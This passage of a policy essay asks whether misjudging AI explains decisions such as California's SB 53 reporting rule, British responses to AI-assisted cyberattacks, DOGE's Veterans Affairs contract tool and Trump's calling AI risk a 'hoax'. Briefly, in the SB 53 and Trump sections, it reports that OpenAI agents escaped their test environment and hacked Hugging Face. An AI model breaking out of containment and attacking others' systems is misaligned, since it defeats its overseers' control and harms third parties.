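Lobbying explains SB 53's narrow scope better than any belief about compute does. In 2024 the California legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, also by Senator Scott Wiener. Eight of the state's members of Congress intervened against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. This was a reasonable point about capability, and Kaplan's figures support part of it. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and so also leaves out smaller models. He probably would not have signed it if their danger had been his main reason for the veto.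 *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had also weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry.

The AI industry is divided over the Illinois law, which adds outside audits to California's requirements. A network backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the law and that it passed the Illinois House unanimously.

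In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California officials said the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a hack of a website normally doesn't.

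The number of operations was irrelevant here. Legislators had pictured a loss of control as something that hurts people physically, but the first well-known case was a hack. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks, but only if they kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the hack, because it required reports when a model's autonomous behaviour raised the risk of critical harm.

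*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way out, because the law makes companies supply the evidence for later laws. That works only if companies must report the incidents from which legislators would learn most. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). He seems to have changed course because of the incidents, which by then nobody had to forecast.

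### AI-assisted cyberattacks in Britain

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's agency for defending computer systems, predicted well in advance that AI would help attackers. In May 2025 it judged that AI would make parts of an attack faster and more effective, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. That date now looks slightly late. Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network in April 2026, and the Hugging Face hack followed in July. But the simulation had no defenders, so the forecast was off by months at most.

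By June 2026 officials had caught up with what AI could do. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, repeated the warning on 3 November, saying that the danger came from old weaknesses "tolerated for far too long", which attackers could now find and use at a scale that was once unimaginable. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that software makers were already fixing flaws at a record rate, with more than a thousand fixed in the Linux kernel in a month, but that experts hadn't yet seen attackers exploit more flaws than before.

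Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are consistent if attackers were mostly using weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and the agency said that none of the weaknesses it saw were new. Attackers combined hacking software, originally written for security testers, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

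Governments had done more to prepare warnings than to secure their computers. In *Cyber chief*, the announcement of its annual report, the NCSC says "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. It also expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. At the start of December it was still publicly calling for a response.

Organisations probably put off replacing old software mainly because of money. They had reasons to replace it long before AI could find its security holes, but they would certainly have to pay for the upgrade and might never be attacked. Underestimating AI may have made the delay worse, since a hospital manager who thinks of AI as a chatbot has little reason to bring a server upgrade forward by two years. No survey measures how often managers reasoned this way. But the government agency responsible for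 estimating the threat got it nearly right, and many organisations stayed exposed anyway.

Compute rules that cover only the largest models would have done little to stop the attacks, because attackers could use cheap open models. A company's decision to hold back its strongest model would also have done little to stop them, although it did give software makers time to fix flaws. On the evidence available in June, governments had good reason to spend more on ordinary security as well as on frontier models. This was among the least controversial policies proposed that year.

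### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In 2025 American officials trusted AI too much. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk promoted, wanted to cancel contracts across the federal government. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, DOGE software engineer Sahil Lavingia built an AI tool to identify contracts the department could do without. He had no background in health care or government.

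ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). The tool sent a language model the first 10,000 characters (roughly 2,500 words) of each contract and asked whether the contract was "munchable". The model had to judge, among other things, whether the department's staff could easily do the work, but its instructions didn't describe what those staff could do.

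The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable." It also invented contract values, listing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values would total more than $34 billion, and anyone who had compared a few of them with the department's records would have found the mistake.

The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. It isn't clear how many of those the department cancelled because of the tool, since people also reviewed the contracts and the department didn't publish its reasons. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output.

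This was an overestimate of the AI's reliability more than of its skill. Language models in 2025 could summarise a contract well, and a tool that did only that would have saved staff some time. But the model was asked for a verdict that depended on facts that weren't in the contract. The model was old and cheap, but a better one would have lacked the same facts. The program, not the AI, was at fault for reading only the opening pages, and this shows how little its users had checked the tool.

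The tool existed because DOGE was ideologically committed to cutting spending. An executive order of 26 February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and with so little time, officials would probably have cancelled many on thin evidence even without AI. If they had judged the tool correctly, they would have looked at different contracts and perhaps kept the sequencing machine, but they would still have cut quickly. Lavingia seems to have understood his tool's limits fairly well, so the haste of the people around him did more damage than his own beliefs about AI.

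### Trump and the "hoax"

In September 2026 Amodei again called for AI companies to slow down together, accept outside audits and work with governments on international guardrails. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* reports that President Trump responded by calling the fears a hoax and saying that a president with a high IQ was all the guardrail AI needed. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology and its data centres.

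On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force of his first term. He promised that the government would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth (Earle, *Trump announces creation of 'AI Force'*, 2026). Officials would look for bad behaviour and deal with it under existing criminal law. By the end of the month Trump had met technology leaders, who signed a "morally binding" agreement to regulate themselves (The Patriot Post, *Will 'Self-Policing' Be Sufficient for 'Super Intelligence'?*, 2026).

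His tone then softened, but his policy hardly changed. On 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

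Trump was disputing how dangerous AI is and whether the people who worry about it are sincere, not how capable it is. He called AI an "incredible" industry, and the task force is named after superintelligence. He was wrong about sincerity. AI researchers told Grace and colleagues that extinction was a real possibility in 2023, long before this argument, and many of them earn their living from AI. Calling the danger a "hoax" was also too broad. Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would kill people, but AI agents had escaped and broken into another company's systems two months earlier.

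Political motives fit Trump's statements much better than a belief about what AI can do does. He put AI fears on a list of supposed Democratic hoaxes that also included global warming and his own impeachment, treating them as one more attack by his opponents. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) also describes him as recasting the AI safety debate in personal terms. China was another consistent theme. The day after the AI Force announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to meet China's premier, Li Qiang, with AI on the agenda.

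Industry influence explains less than it might seem to. The self-regulation agreement suited companies that wanted no new laws, but Amodei, who runs one of the largest, had asked for audits and a slowdown. The same administration could also be very strict with a company. According to Anthropic, it issued an export control directive some time after Claude Fable 5 came out in June, suspending all access to that model and to Mythos 5. Export controls exist to keep technology out of foreign hands, so the order fits rivalry with other countries better than it fits a hoax or a general fear of AI.

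The softer tone in October and November may have been a response to voters. Two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation that autumn, and the midterm elections were in early November. AI's abilities didn't change enough in those seven weeks to explain the shift in tone.

### What legislators believe about AI

In all these cases, we have to guess at decision-makers' beliefs from speeches and drafts, which politicians write to persuade people. Surveys would be better evidence, but they mostly cover local politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed American local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Many felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. They expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, as well as benefits for innovation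 and infrastructure.

Most officials supported government oversight in both years. Democrats were more strongly in favour, but by 2023 a majority of Republicans supported it too. Republicans may have changed their minds about what AI can do after seeing ChatGPT, or the shift may have come from more news about AI or a different mix of Republicans answering. The survey was mainly about effects and policies, so it can't show how capable the officials thought AI was.

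The survey of Canadian local politicians has a similar limit, since its questions were about whether technology replaces workers or helps them. Neither survey covers the national legislators and governors who made most of the decisions described here. The local officials' admission that they felt poorly informed is still useful, because poorly informed officials have to rely on someone else's estimate of what AI can do. Von der Leyen's case suggests that company leaders are often the easiest source.

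### Overestimates, underestimates and neither

The table sorts the decisions by the error that mattered most. The EU appears twice because the 2021 draft and von der Leyen's forecast allegedly erred in opposite directions.

| Decision | Estimate of AI | Would a better estimate have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft without rules for general-purpose models, 2021 | Underestimate of range | Yes, and lawmakers did change it |
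| Von der Leyen's forecast, 2025 | Neither, though the evidence for it was poor | Probably not, because Europe wanted more computing power anyway |
| Compute line of 10^26 in US state laws, from 2025 | Underestimate of what smaller training runs could produce | Partly, because legislators also wanted to spare smaller companies |
| Weak defences against AI-assisted attacks, 2026 | Mostly neither | Probably not, because officials gave warnings and organisations put off the cost |
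| Veterans Affairs contract tool, 2025 | Overestimate of reliability | Partly, because the cuts would have gone ahead |
| Trump's opposition to regulation, 2026 | Neither | Probably not, because he disputed the danger and not the capability |

Only the EU draft clearly rested on a wrong estimate. It was also the easiest to fix, because evidence of the error arrived during the three years before the law passed. California's reporting rule was already nine months old when the Hugging Face hack happened, and it did not cover the hack.

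Policymakers can misjudge what AI can do and still put the right risk first. In 2021 biased hiring software was a documented problem and general-purpose models capable of serious harm were not, so the Commission was right to start with hiring software, though it should have left room for general-purpose models. SB 53's reporting rule is the clearest case of putting the wrong risk first. By September 2025, tests of models already pointed to hacking as an early danger, but legislators still required developers to report a loss of control only if it caused bodily injury.

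These decisions became well known because something went wrong or somebody complained. A law based on a correct estimate would have attracted much less attention, so these cases can't show how often governments misjudge AI.
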